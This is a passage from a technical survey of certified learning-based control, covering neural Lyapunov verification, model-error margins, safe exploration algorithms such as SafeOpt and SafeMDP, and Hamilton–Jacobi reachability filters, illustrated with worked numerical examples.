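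*Bound propagation* replaces each nonlinear operation with linear upper and lower bounds that hold over a box of states. Suppose the task is to prove that

$$F(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 0.5x + 0.1$$

is positive on $[-1,1]$. Its true minimum is 0.1. Bounding the terms separately gives $0 - 0.5 + 0.1 = -0.4$, which proves nothing, because the two worst cases occur at different values of $x$. But $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \ge ax$ holds for any slope $a$ between 0 and 1, and with $a = 0.5$ the terms in $x$ cancel and leave $F \ge 0.1$. Splitting the interval at zero also works, because the ReLU is exactly linear on each half.

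The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*. It first searches for a violation by gradient descent, then tries to bound $F$ over the whole box, and finally splits the box wherever the bounds are inconclusive. A GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. If time runs out, the tool returns "unknown", which means the certificate may or may not be valid.

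The verifier needs a box, whereas a region of attraction is a level set. Earlier methods therefore proved the decrease over a whole box $\mathcal{B}$ and then took the largest level set inside it. Yang and colleagues instead verify that every $x$ in $\mathcal{B}$ satisfies

$$\big(F(x) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ f(x,\pi(x)) \in \mathcal{B}\big) \quad\text{or}\quad V(x) \ge \rho .$$

States outside the level set no longer have to satisfy the decrease condition, and the certified region can extend to the edges of the box. In their example, each step shrinks the state by 10%, $V$ is the squared distance from the origin and $\mathcal{B} = [-1,1]^2$. The old approach certifies the unit disc, or 79% of the square, and the new one certifies the whole square. In six dimensions, the unit ball would fill 8% of the box.

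They also found that gradient searches, which take little compute, produce counterexamples good enough for training, so the compute-intensive proof has to run only once, at the end. The table compares their verifier with an earlier mixed-integer verifier by Wu and colleagues on networks trained with the earlier method.

| System | States | Bound propagation | Mixed-integer program |
|---|---|---|---|
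| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 s | 7.8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s |

For the aircraft, Yang and colleagues found that the mixed-integer code had skipped parts of the box. To keep the timing comparison fair, they checked only the parts that code had covered. The corrected code failed on this system. A computer proof can therefore be wrong if the program or its specification is wrong.

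Verifying their own networks took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 1.1 hours for a six-state planar quadrotor, and 8.9 hours for a quadrotor that had to estimate its state from six lidar rays, a problem with eight variables. With the older formulation, gradient searches kept finding violations on both quadrotors, so a proof was impossible.

Training can also make a network easier to verify. *Certified training* replaces the loss at sampled states with a loss on the verifier's bounds. If $\underline{g}_j$ is the proven lower bound on box $j$ of the state space for a quantity that must be positive, the loss is the average of $\max(0,-\underline{g}_j)$, and the algorithm splits boxes whose bounds stay negative. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), Li and colleagues report that verifying a quadrotor controller trained this way can be five times faster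 than verifying one trained on counterexamples. They follow the network architectures of Yang and colleagues, so the speed-up probably comes from the training rather than from smaller networks.

### The margin from model to true system

All of these proofs concern the equations that the engineer enters into the verifier. If the equations are a learned model $\hat f$ with error at most $\varepsilon$, and $V$ has Lipschitz constant $L_V$, then

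$$V(f(x,\pi(x))) \le V(\hat f(x,\pi(x))) + L_V\,\varepsilon .$$

If $V$ decreases by $c$ on the model, it therefore also decreases on the true system when $c > L_V\varepsilon$. With $c = 0.05$ and $L_V = 3$, an error of 0.01 can reduce the decrease by up to 0.03, which leaves at least 0.02. An error of 0.02 could reduce it by 0.06, so $V$ might rise by 0.01 and a decrease is no longer guaranteed. The error must stay below $0.05/3 \approx 0.017$. Rescaling $V$ doesn't change this limit, because it multiplies $c$ and $L_V$ by the same factor.

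Near the target, $V$ is too small to fall by a fixed amount. With a proportional decrease of $\kappa = 0.1$ and an error of 0.01, the true system satisfies

$$V_{k+1} \le 0.9\,V_k + 0.03 .$$

The state is then guaranteed to converge to the set where $V \le 0.3$, but not to the target itself. Safety requires only that the set $\{V \le 1\}$ be invariant, which holds as long as $0.9 + 3\varepsilon \le 1$ and so allows errors of up to 0.033. If the certified region touches the edge of the verified box, the model's next state must also stay at least $\varepsilon$ inside the box.

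The product $L_V\varepsilon$ uses the steepest slope of $V$ anywhere. Li and colleagues show how to verify a Lyapunov condition over states and bounded disturbances together. An engineer could treat the model error as such a disturbance, and the verifier would then use the actual slope of $V$ at each point. But with a separate error for each state variable, the verifier would have to split twelve variables instead of six for a six-state system.

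### Fitting the model first

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, build the margin into the training loop. They fit a network $\hat f$ to samples of the unknown dynamics, then train a Lyapunov function and a controller on $\hat f$ while an SMT solver looks for counterexamples. In continuous time, the solver has to prove $\nabla V^\top\hat f < -\beta$, where

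$$\beta > M\,(K_f\,\delta + e + K_{\hat f}\,\delta) .$$

Here $M$ is an upper bound on the length of $\nabla V$. The bracketed term is the earlier Lipschitz bound on a neural network's error, where $e$ is the largest model error on the samples and $\delta$ is the largest distance from any state-input pair to the nearest sample. $K_f$ and $K_{\hat f}$ are the Lipschitz constants of the true dynamics and the model.

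Suppose $M = 3$, both Lipschitz constants are 2, and $\delta = e = 0.002$. The model error is then at most 0.01 everywhere, and $\beta$ must exceed 0.03. But if there are two states and one input, each between −1 and 1, covering them this densely takes more than 200 million samples. Increasing $\delta$ to 0.02 reduces the number of samples by a factor of about 1,000 but raises the required $\beta$ to about 0.25. Zhou and colleagues penalize the gradient of $V$ in the loss to keep $\beta$ small.

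They assume that $K_f$ and the linearised dynamics around the target are known. The experiments covered the Van der Pol oscillator, an inverted pendulum and a vehicle following a path, each with two states. The certified regions were comparable to those computed with the true dynamics and improved on those of a linear-quadratic regulator.

### Dynamics that are stable by construction

Kolter and Manek, in *Learning Stable Deep Dynamics Models* (2019), train the model and the Lyapunov function together and need no verifier. Their systems have no control input. One network proposes a motion $\tilde f(x)$, and a formula removes whatever part of it would stop $V$ from falling fast enough:

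$$\hat f(x) = \tilde f(x) - \frac{\max\big(0,\ \nabla V^\top\tilde f(x) + \alpha V(x)\big)}{\|\nabla V\|^2}\,\nabla V .$$

The formula projects the predicted motion in the same way that a barrier filter projects an input. For $V = \|x\|^2$ at the state $(1,0)$, the gradient is $(2,0)$. If the network outputs the motion $(0.5, 1)$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the formula changes it to $(-0.05, 1)$, so $V$ falls at a rate of exactly 0.1. The condition holds at every state and for any network weights, even badly trained ones.

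The stability guarantee holds only for the model. If the real system moves at $(0.5, 1)$, $V$ rises at a rate of 1 while the model predicts it falls. The construction is useful when engineers already know the system is stable, as with a pendulum that loses energy to friction, because it rules out models that contradict this knowledge. It can't provide evidence of stability, since it would give a stable model of any system.

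Milder forms of joint training raise the same worry. If one loss rewards both accuracy and a valid certificate, training can lower it by bending the model toward something easy to certify. Take a system that diverges slowly, $x_{k+1} = 1.02\,x_k$, with $V = |x|$, and fit a model $x_{k+1} = \hat a x_k$ by minimising

$$(\hat a - 1.02)^2 + 0.24\,\max(0,\ \hat a - 0.9) .$$

The minimum is at $\hat a = 0.9$. The certificate holds perfectly for the model, decreasing by 10% per step, but the real system still diverges.

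With the margin, the test fails at $x = 1$, because the certified decrease is 0.1 but the model error is 0.12 and $L_V = 1$. In general, if $V$ falls by $c$ in the model but doesn't fall in reality, the predicted and real next states must be at least $c/L_V$ apart. A valid error bound below $c/L_V$ therefore rules out a false certificate, however the model was trained.

In practice, the objection then applies to the error bound. A small average error on held-out data is not enough, because the average can be 0.001 while the error is 0.05 on 2% of the region. Joint training also distorts the model most where the conditions are hardest to satisfy, which may be near the edge of the region, where data are often scarce. Held-out measurements are most useful there, although a Lipschitz constant or a similar assumption is still needed to bound the error between them. Zhou and colleagues avoid this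 distortion by fitting the model before the certificate. Their controller could still learn to use inputs for which the model is too optimistic, but the error bound covers every state and input.

### Certificates for black-box systems

Sablas, the method of Qin and colleagues, uses the learned model only to improve the controller and takes the values in the loss from the real system. Training needs to know how $h$ at the next state would change if the controller acted differently, and a black-box system provides no such derivative. A loss computed entirely from a learned model has derivatives but contains the model error. Qin and colleagues combine the two:

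$$\bar s = \hat s + \mathrm{const}(s^{\text{real}} - \hat s),$$

where $\hat s$ is the model's next state, $s^{\text{real}}$ is the measured one, and "const" tells the training software to treat the difference as a fixed number. The value of $\bar s$ is exactly the measured state, while its derivative comes from the model.

Suppose a car at 10 m/s brakes fully for 0.1 s. The model predicts a speed of 9.5 m/s, but the sensors measure 9.6 m/s. The loss uses the measured speed, so it reflects that the car's brakes are weaker than the model predicts. The model's derivative of speed with respect to braking is too large by a quarter, but training still moves the controller in the right direction because the derivative has the right sign.

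In simulation, Qin and colleagues flew a drone through a city with 1,024 other drones and steered a ship through a valley with 32 other ships. They report safety and task completion rates of nearly 100%, using a tenth of the training data that earlier safe reinforcement learning methods used. They also report a high safety rate even with large errors in the model.

They state that the barrier certificate holds on the real system if training converges. Here, convergence means the loss reaches zero on sampled states, which supports a statistical claim about similar states but not a proof for all of them. An SMT solver or α,β-CROWN can't provide that proof because the real system is a black box, with no equations to check. To extend the result to states between the samples, an engineer would again have to assume a Lipschitz constant for the system.

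## Enlarging the certified safe set while exploring

A certificate covers only the region where the model error is small enough, and that is usually the region near the data. To certify more, engineers need data from outside it, where an experiment could end in a crash. Safe exploration avoids this by growing the region in a loop:

1. Start from a small set that engineers already know to be safe.
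2. Collect data inside the set.
3. Use the data to tighten the error bound.
4. Add every point that the tighter bound proves safe, and return to step 2.

Every version of the loop makes four assumptions. First, a *safe seed* is available to start from, such as a cautious controller that performs poorly. Second, the error bound is valid. Third, the unknown function is regular, for instance Lipschitz continuous, because otherwise a safe measurement would give no information about neighbouring points. Fourth, the system can return safely from every point it visits.

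### One controller setting at a time

SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the loop to controller tuning. Each setting $a$, such as a feedback gain, has an unknown safety value $q(a)$ that must not be negative. A test run gives a noisy measurement of this value, so the method doesn't need a model of the dynamics.

Suppose a test at a gain of 1 gives a safety value of 0.6, the noise is at most 0.1, and $q$ has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The true value there is at least 0.5. At a distance $r$ from this gain, it is at least $0.5 - 2r$, so all gains within 0.25 are safe. If the next test, at 1.25, gives 0.3, the true value there is at least 0.2 and the certified range extends by another 0.1, to 1.35. If the test instead gives 0.1 or less, the range does not grow, although the true value may be as high as 0.2. The loop therefore tends to stop a little short of the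 true edge.

LoSBO uses this rule. SafeOpt replaces "measurement minus noise limit" with the lower confidence bound of a Gaussian process (GP), which can combine information from several measurements. It tests only settings that might be the best one, or *expanders*, which are settings that could certify new ones if their result matched their upper confidence bound.

The original SafeOpt defines safety as a minimum level of performance. In *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) separate safety from performance, because a drone with high gains may follow its path closely and still overshoot or exceed its input limits. Their version learns one safety function per constraint, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle during a flight. They tuned controllers on a real quadrotor with it and reused what they learned at one flying speed at other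 speeds.

### Safe, reachable and escapable

After each test flight, an engineer can reset the drone and choose any certified setting. A robot that explores physical states has to travel to them and needs a way out. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, therefore add two more conditions. Their robot moves on a grid with known, deterministic moves, but it doesn't know which states are safe. From a certified set $S$, it may expand to

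$$R(S) = R^{\text{safe}}(S)\,\cap\,R^{\text{reach}}(S)\,\cap\,R^{\text{ret}}(S).$$

- $R^{\text{safe}}(S)$ contains the states that the Lipschitz rule certifies from measurements in $S$.
- $R^{\text{reach}}(S)$ contains the states that the robot can reach from $S$ in one move.
- $R^{\text{ret}}(S)$ contains the states from which it can return to $S$ through certified states, in any number of moves.

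Without the return condition, a rover could drive down into a crater without damage and then get stuck because every way out is too steep. The slope condition would not prevent this, because it permits each move down.

Turchetta and colleagues tested their algorithm, SafeMDP, on elevation data from a 120 by 70 m area of Mars. The rover fails on climbs steeper than 30°, so they set the limit at 25°, or 47 cm of height per metre. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without an unsafe move. A version without the return condition soon got stuck. A version without the slope condition crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted an unsafe move. A third version, which kept both conditions but ignored expanders, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

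The theorem bounds the probability of any unsafe move over the whole run. In the experiment, however, Turchetta and colleagues used a small constant confidence factor, intended to provide safety in each iteration separately, and tuned the kernel for both safety and progress. If the iterations were independent, 525 without a failure would suggest a risk below about 0.6% per iteration, but a rover on a long mission would need a much lower risk.

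### Growing a Lyapunov level set

SafeMDP assumes that the robot's dynamics are known. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption and learns the dynamics with a GP while improving the policy. The certified set is a level set $\mathcal V(c) = \{x : v(x) \le c\}$ of a Lyapunov function $v$, and exploration is meant to enlarge it by increasing $c$.

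The GP predicts the next state $\mu(x,u)$ with an error of at most $\beta\sigma(x,u)$. With the usual Lipschitz margin for model error, $v$ at the true next state is at most

$$\bar v(x,u) = v(\mu(x,u)) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,u).$$

The algorithm checks the decrease of $v$ on a grid in which every state lies within $\tau$ of a grid point. For the policy $\pi$, each grid point in the level set has to satisfy

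$$\bar v(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_\Delta\,\tau, \qquad L_\Delta = L_vL_f(L_\pi+1)+L_v,$$

where $L_v$, $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of $v$, the dynamics and the policy, and $L_\Delta\tau$ is the grid margin. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

1. Improve the policy on the mean model, with a penalty where the decrease condition fails.
2. Find the largest $c$ for which every grid point in $\mathcal V(c)$ satisfies the condition.
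3. Find state-input pairs in the level set with $\bar v(x,u) \le c$.
4. Among these pairs, choose the one with the most uncertain outcome, drive there with the current policy, apply the input and update the GP.

In an example with one state variable, $v = |x|$ and a grid margin of 0.03, the model predicts that the policy moves the system from $x = 0.5$ to 0.40. If the error bound is 0.08, $\bar v$ is $0.40 + 0.08 = 0.48$, which is not below $0.5 - 0.03 = 0.47$, so the certified set can't extend to 0.5. After more measurements nearby, the bound falls to 0.06 and $\bar v$ to 0.46, so the condition holds at this point.

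An exploratory input doesn't have to decrease $v$, as long as the next state stays inside the level set. For example, with $c = 0.5$, the system may try an input at $x = 0.3$ that should take it to 0.42, with an error of at most 0.07. The next state is then at most 0.49, and the certified policy, serving as the backup controller, brings the system back from there.

The proof leaves out a small neighbourhood of the target, as any grid check does. There, the method relies on an initial policy already known to be stable in a small region.

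With probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified set always lies inside the true region of attraction and no exploratory input takes the system out of it. After a finite number of measurements, the algorithm has also certified at least as much as it could if the next value of $v$ were known to within $\varepsilon$ throughout the safe set. The number of measurements grows in proportion to the number of state-input pairs on the grid, so although a finer grid reduces the margin, it weakens the bound on exploration. The exploration result also assumes that the system can reach any state in the level set to take a measurement there.

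Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The prior model had too low a mass and no friction. They used the policy's predicted total future cost as the Lyapunov function, which decreases as the system moves toward the target. After 50 measurements, a neural network policy had a much larger certified region than the initial policy and performed far better, and the pendulum never fell.

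The practical version loses the exploration guarantee because it only approximates the policy optimisation. Berkenkamp and colleagues also set $\beta = 2$, which gives a high-probability bound for each state but not for all states together. The certified region did lie inside the true one, which they could check because they had the simulator's equations, but they showed this for only one system with two states.

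*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016), an earlier version of the method for a fixed policy, compares the learned region with one computed from the prior model alone. On a simulated pendulum, the prior model had the wrong mass and friction, and the region computed from it included unsafe states. The region learned with the GP's error bound was conservative.

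### Counting the measurements

Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems*, give a sample count that does not depend on a grid. They again assume that the dynamics are known, but now work in continuous space and time. The constraint $q(x) \ge 0$, which could represent the location of obstacles, is unknown, and a GP gives lower and upper bounds on $q$. The robot looks for any state where these bounds are at least $\varepsilon$ apart and that it can reach and return from along a path where the lower bound is non-negative. It measures $q$ there, returns to a safe set, and repeats until no such state remains.

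The loop has to end because every measurement at an uncertain point provides a minimum amount of information about $q$, while the kernel limits how much information $n$ measurements can provide in total. This limit is the maximum information gain $\gamma_n$. Comparing the two gives

$$n \le \frac{C\,\beta_n^2\,\gamma_n}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad C = \frac{8}{\ln(1+\sigma^{-2})},$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level. For common kernels, $\beta_n^2\gamma_n$ grows more slowly than $n$, so the inequality fails for large $n$.

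With $\sigma = 0.1$, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, $\gamma = 10$ and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives $\beta \approx 3.6$ and at most about 5,600 measurements if the norm of $q$ is at most 2. Raising the assumed norm bound to 10 raises the limit to about 58,000, so a cautious guess at the norm weakens the guarantee on exploration by a factor of about ten. A real run may need far fewer measurements than either limit.

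Earlier theorems for grids applied only if the robot visited the most uncertain point each time. Here the robot can visit any sufficiently uncertain point, so it can choose a convenient one. If a trip takes at most $T$ seconds and crossing the safe set takes at most $T_c$, the whole exploration takes at most $n(T+T_c)$.

When the loop ends, the robot has certified every state that it could reach and leave again along a path with $q \ge \varepsilon$. This result also assumes that the robot can get arbitrarily close to the edge of the certified region and still return, which holds for many cars, wheeled robots and drones. The assumption fails for a pendulum that can only rotate counterclockwise and has an obstacle somewhere ahead. The pendulum must move closer to locate the obstacle but can't turn back after detecting it, so no algorithm can explore such a system fully and stay safe.

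A robot with a destination doesn't need to explore everything. The predictive controller SageMPC also keeps an *optimistic* set of states that the data haven't shown to be unsafe. It picks the best destination in this set and takes measurements near that destination, at safe points where the model is still uncertain. It stops exploring once a certified destination is at least as good as the best one in the optimistic set. SageMPC replans after every measurement instead of returning to the start, although each plan must still end in the safe set.

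Prajapat and colleagues simulated 40 runs of a wheeled robot in ten random environments. Every variant explored the full safely reachable area without violating a constraint, and replanning made exploration faster. The conditions were favourable because they drew the constraints from a GP, added almost no noise, and gave one variant the true Lipschitz constant. Their confidence intervals also extended only about 1.7 standard deviations to each side, less than the theorem would require. With learned dynamics, the robot would also need a tube around every trip out and back.

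### Sets of safe policies

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) returns to unknown dynamics and replaces the set of safe states with a set of safe policies. A policy is safe if its expected cumulative cost over an episode, $J_c(\pi,f)$, is at most $d$ under the true dynamics $f$. This constraint comes from constrained reinforcement learning, and a policy can satisfy it while occasionally crashing.

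The GP determines a set $\mathcal M_n$ of dynamics that are still plausible after $n$ episodes. ActSafe adds a policy $\pi$ to the safe set if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

$$\max_{f\in\mathcal M_n} J_c(\pi',f) + D(\pi,\pi') \le d .$$

The distance $D$ bounds how much the cost of $\pi$ can exceed that of $\pi'$, so this is the SafeOpt rule with policies in place of settings. ActSafe first runs the safe policies predicted to visit the most uncertain states. After a fixed number of episodes, it switches to the safe policy with the highest reward.

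The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every episode's policy is safe. It also gives a number of episodes after which the final policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one reachable in a chosen number of expansions. As and colleagues believe this is the first such result for model-based learning with continuous states and actions. They compare it with methods like Koller and colleagues' exploring controller, which is guaranteed to be safe but not to find a good policy.

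The numbers in the theorem are far from practical. The required number of episodes grows with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies it by at least 64. The distance $D$ also makes the rule very strict. For episodes of 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step, Lipschitz constants of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, two policies whose actions differ by only 0.00001 are about 1 apart. The rule can't certify this change if the safe policy's cost is less than 1 below the limit.

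The practical version therefore drops $D$ and accepts any policy whose worst-case cost over the plausible models is at most $d$. Such a policy is still safe if the true dynamics are among those models. On a simulated pendulum and a cart-pole, with GP models, ActSafe incurred no safety cost during ten episodes of exploration. A version that planned with the mean model alone incurred costs but ended with a higher reward.

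For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues use an ensemble of neural networks. Their method, ActSafe, exceeded the cost limits much less than earlier methods did. But all methods first collected 200,000 steps of data without a penalty for unsafe behaviour, because an untrained network can't predict which policies are safe. The experiments show that a model trained on some data can guide careful exploration. They don't test whether a robot could start from a small safe seed. On hardware, the robot might crash during those first 200,000 steps.

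### Terminal sets from earlier runs

A predictive controller can also enlarge its safe set without exploring deliberately. Ugo Rosolia and Francesco Borrelli developed a form of MPC for repeated tasks in which every successful run adds to the terminal set. If a run reached the goal without violating the constraints, a later plan can safely end at any state along it, because the recorded inputs lead from there to the goal.

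The car with a one-second horizon had no feasible plan at 10 m/s when every plan had to end at rest. Suppose a human driver provides the safe seed by braking from 10 m/s, 10.5 m from the wall, and stopping half a metre short of it. One second after braking begins, the car is 3 m from the wall at 5 m/s. If this state is in the terminal set, the controller has a one-second plan from the driver's starting point. New runs that end in stored states can pass through new states on the way, so the set grows with each run.

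If the terminal set contains only recorded states, a plan must end exactly at one of them, which is a severe restriction. For linear dynamics and convex constraints, any weighted average of two successful runs is also a successful run, so the terminal set can include the convex hull of the recorded states. This fails for a robot that passed an obstacle once on the left and once on the right, because an average of the two runs can go through the obstacle.

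The argument also assumes that the system will respond to the recorded inputs the same way again. If the brakes wear from 5 to 4 m/s², the car needs 3.1 m to stop from 5 m/s, and the stored state with 3 m of room is no longer safe. With model error, the controller needs a margin around each stored run. UPSi grows its terminal set without such a proof.

### Exploring when the filter has no safe input

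SafeOpt explores to improve performance, whereas Capone and colleagues' barrier-function filter explores because it cannot prove any input safe. The filter tries the input with the highest upper confidence bound on $\dot h$. The counting argument also explains why this search ends.

By assumption, the best allowed input achieves $\dot h \ge -\alpha h + \varepsilon$, so the highest upper bound over the allowed inputs is at least $-\alpha h + \varepsilon$. The filter starts exploring once no input has a lower bound above $-\alpha h + \varepsilon/2$, and it chooses the input with the highest upper bound. The two bounds for that input are therefore at least $\varepsilon/2$ apart, so measuring its effect must provide a minimum amount of information. As in Prajapat and colleagues' proof, this can happen only a limited number of times.

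The safe set is fixed here, and the seed is a starting state far enough from its edge. Capone and colleagues suggest combining this with gradual growth, by first restricting the system to a region that is easy to control and then enlarging that region as data arrive. They also suggest exploring before the filter runs out of safe inputs, which would leave more distance for failed attempts.

### Gaps and false certificates

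The Lipschitz rule cannot expand the safe set across an unsafe gap. If $b$ is unsafe, then $q(b) < 0$, and every safe point $a$ has $q(a) < L\|a-b\|$. A valid measurement at $a$ certifies a radius of at most $q(a)/L$, which is less than the distance to $b$. The certified neighbourhoods therefore contain no unsafe points, so no chain of them leads to a separate safe region. Suppose a drone is safe with gains from 0.5 to 1.5 and from 2 to 4, but oscillates with gains in between. If the best gain is 3, a search that starts at 1 will not find it. The theorem for Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig's version of SafeOpt therefore guarantees only the best setting that is safely reachable from the seed.

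GoSafeOpt, a 2023 method by Sukhija and colleagues, can get around the gap for controller settings by trying a setting outside the certified range and switching back to a safe one when the system's state approaches the boundary of the safe set. A dynamics model can also help, because it may certify a policy unlike any tested one if that policy visits only well-known states. A rover that has to cross a ravine to reach a safe plateau can use neither approach.

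The more serious danger is an invalid bound. If the true Lipschitz constant in the gain example is 3 but the algorithm assumes 2, the first measurement still certifies a gain of 1.25, where the true safety value could be as low as $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$. Fiedler and colleagues observed violations of this kind when they tested SafeOpt with GP bounds that were too narrow. Exploration makes such violations more likely because the algorithm chooses uncertain points near the edge of the certified set, where a small error can cause a failure.

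SafeMDP and several of the other algorithms also keep the highest lower bound they have ever computed for each point, so the safe set never shrinks. As with nested parameter sets, this makes a mistake permanent. Measurements that contradict the bound may expose the error, but the system may have to visit the unsafe point to obtain them. The point wrongly certified as safe can also be on the return path. For example, a rover could drive into a crater and then find that the slope it had planned to climb is too steep.

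## Reachability filters and learned safety critics

Safe exploration starts from a small set of safe states and adds to it. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability instead works backward from the failure states to find the largest safe set for the assumed dynamics. It also gives each state a value, which a filter can use to determine how close the system is to the edge of that set.

### The value of a state

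Let $l(x)$ be a safety margin that is negative exactly where the system has failed, such as the distance to a wall. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur from there on, if the controller does its best and the disturbance does its worst:

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controller}}\ \min_{\text{disturbance}}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ l(x_t).$$

The controller can avoid failure exactly when $V(x) \ge 0$. For the car, the best controller brakes fully, and the car is closest to the wall when it stops, so $V = d - v^2/(2a)$. At 13 m from the wall and 10 m/s, with a braking rate of 5 m/s², $V$ is 3 m.

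Without a disturbance, the value satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{l(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\Big\}.$$

The smallest margin from now on is either the current one or a later one, and the controller can influence only the later ones.

Take a robot with three possible states. In A, where the margin is 1, it can stay put or move to B. B has a margin of 0.5 but always leads to F, where the robot has crashed, the margin is −1, and there is no way out. Starting from $V = l$ and applying the equation until nothing changes gives:

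- $V(F) = -1$
- $V(B) = \min(0.5,\ V(F)) = -1$
- $V(A) = \min(1,\ \max(V(A), V(B))) = \min(1,\ \max(1,-1)) = 1$

B violates no constraint, but its value is as low as that of a crash. A filter that checked only the margin would let the robot move to B, while a filter that uses $V$ keeps it in A.

### Model error as an opponent

To account for model error, reachability treats it as a second player that picks the worst disturbance from a set $\mathcal D(x)$:

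$$V(x) = \min\Big\{l(x),\ \max_u \min_{d\in\mathcal D(x)} V(f(x,u,d))\Big\}.$$

The values can depend very strongly on the model error bound $\mathcal D(x)$. If a gust can push the robot from A to B while it tries to stay at A, $V(A)$ drops from 1 to −1. For the car with an assumed braking rate between 4 and 6 m/s², the value at 13 m is 0.5 m. If the true rate is 3.5 m/s², the correct value is −1.3 m, and the filter lets the car drive on although it can no longer stop in time.

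*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu et al., 2017) learns the disturbance bound with a GP, which models the unknown part of the dynamics as a function $d(x)$ of the state. At each grid point, the GP gives an interval that contains $d(x)$ with 95% probability, and a numerical solver computes $V$ against the worst disturbance in these intervals. The filter passes every input while $V > 0$ and otherwise applies the input that raises $V$ most.

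They also prove that the bound doesn't have to hold everywhere. For example, a drone at a state with $V = 0.6$ must pass through states with $V = 0.5$ before it can crash. If the bound is correct at all of those states, the safe inputs can keep the drone from getting past them, even if the bound is wrong closer to the ground. But the filter then has to intervene at $V = 0.5$ instead of waiting until $V$ reaches zero.

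The filter therefore checks its own bound during operation. It updates the GP with each new measurement and computes the probability that $d(x)$ at the current state still lies in the old interval. If this probability falls below a threshold, the safe controller takes over. Suppose the GP originally predicted a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², which gives a 95% interval of $\pm 0.98$ m/s². If new data move the mean to 0.8 m/s² and leave the standard deviation unchanged, the probability that $d(x)$ lies in the old interval falls to about 64%.

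This check gives only a local guarantee that, with at least the threshold probability, $V$ will not fall at the current state. A stronger version computes the probability that the bound holds everywhere on a surface of equal $V$, but numerical methods at the time could handle only about 25 points per surface.

Fisac and colleagues tested the framework on real quadrotors that flew up and down between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m. In the first test, a learning algorithm started with all its parameters at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. The filter, which used a fixed error bound of ±1.5 m/s², applied full thrust in time. After about a minute, the learned controller roughly followed its target altitude.

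In the second test, the filter replaced the fixed bound with one learned from ten seconds of flight. The new bound was too narrow, so the computed safe set was too large. The measured errors repeatedly approached the bound's limits, and the online check kept the quadrotor away from the ground until the filter had a better bound from 20 seconds of data.

In the third test, a fan blew at the quadrotor from the floor. The quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly without the online check, but with the check on, it turned back before entering the strongest airflow and did not crash.

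The paper describes one flight per setting, which is too few to estimate a failure rate. The fan was also a favourable case because its effect grew gradually toward the floor, so the quadrotor could measure the discrepancy while it still had room to climb. An error that appeared suddenly at the edge of the safe set would leave no time to react.

### Replacing the grid with a network

Computing a new safe set took about two seconds for the quadrotor model, which had only two states. A six-state grid with 100 points per axis would take up 4 terabytes at four bytes per value. This makes it hard to recompute the safe set when the dynamics differ from those assumed. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai instead learn a safe policy in simulation and use it to generate safe sets during operation, starting with a conservative one.

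Neural networks can approximate $V$ without a grid. In continuous time, over a horizon $T$, the value solves

$$\min\Big\{l(x)-V(x,t),\ \ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_u\min_{d\in\mathcal D(x)} \nabla V^\top f(x,u,d)\Big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T)=l(x).$$

The first term keeps the value from exceeding the current margin. Wherever the current margin is not the smallest, the second keeps the value constant when both players act optimally. DeepReach, a method by Somil Bansal and Claire Tomlin, trains a network to make the left side zero at randomly drawn states and times. The method still needs a model and a disturbance bound. As with neural Lyapunov functions, a low training loss doesn't prove that the equation holds between the samples.

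Albert Lin and Somil Bansal proposed a sampling-based check that restores a probabilistic guarantee. A simple version has three steps:

1. Draw $N$ random states and simulate the learned safe controller from each.
2. Find the highest value that the network gave to any state from which the simulation failed.
3. Treat only states above that value as safe.

The scenario approach then applies, with the threshold as the only decision variable. With $N = 13{,}809$ and 99.9999% confidence, a new random state has at most a 0.1% chance of lying above the threshold and still leading to failure. If only half of all states lie above it, up to 0.2% of those may fail.

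The guarantee covers errors in the network but not errors in the model, because the simulator uses that same model. It also requires the simulated disturbances to be the worst case. The 0.1% applies to randomly drawn states, and a task policy that keeps pushing toward the edge of the safe set may visit failing states far more often.

### Learning the value from experience

A *safety critic* is a network that learns the value from recorded or simulated experience, without equations for the dynamics. The safety Bellman equation is poorly suited to training one because it can have many solutions. In the three-state case, $V(A) = \min(1, \max(V(A), -1))$ holds for every $V(A)$ between −1 and 1. A critic that starts with $V(A) = -0.5$ will therefore never correct that value.

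Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, add a discount factor $\gamma < 1$:

$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,l(x) + \gamma\min\Big\{l(x),\ \max_u V(f(x,u))\Big\}.$$

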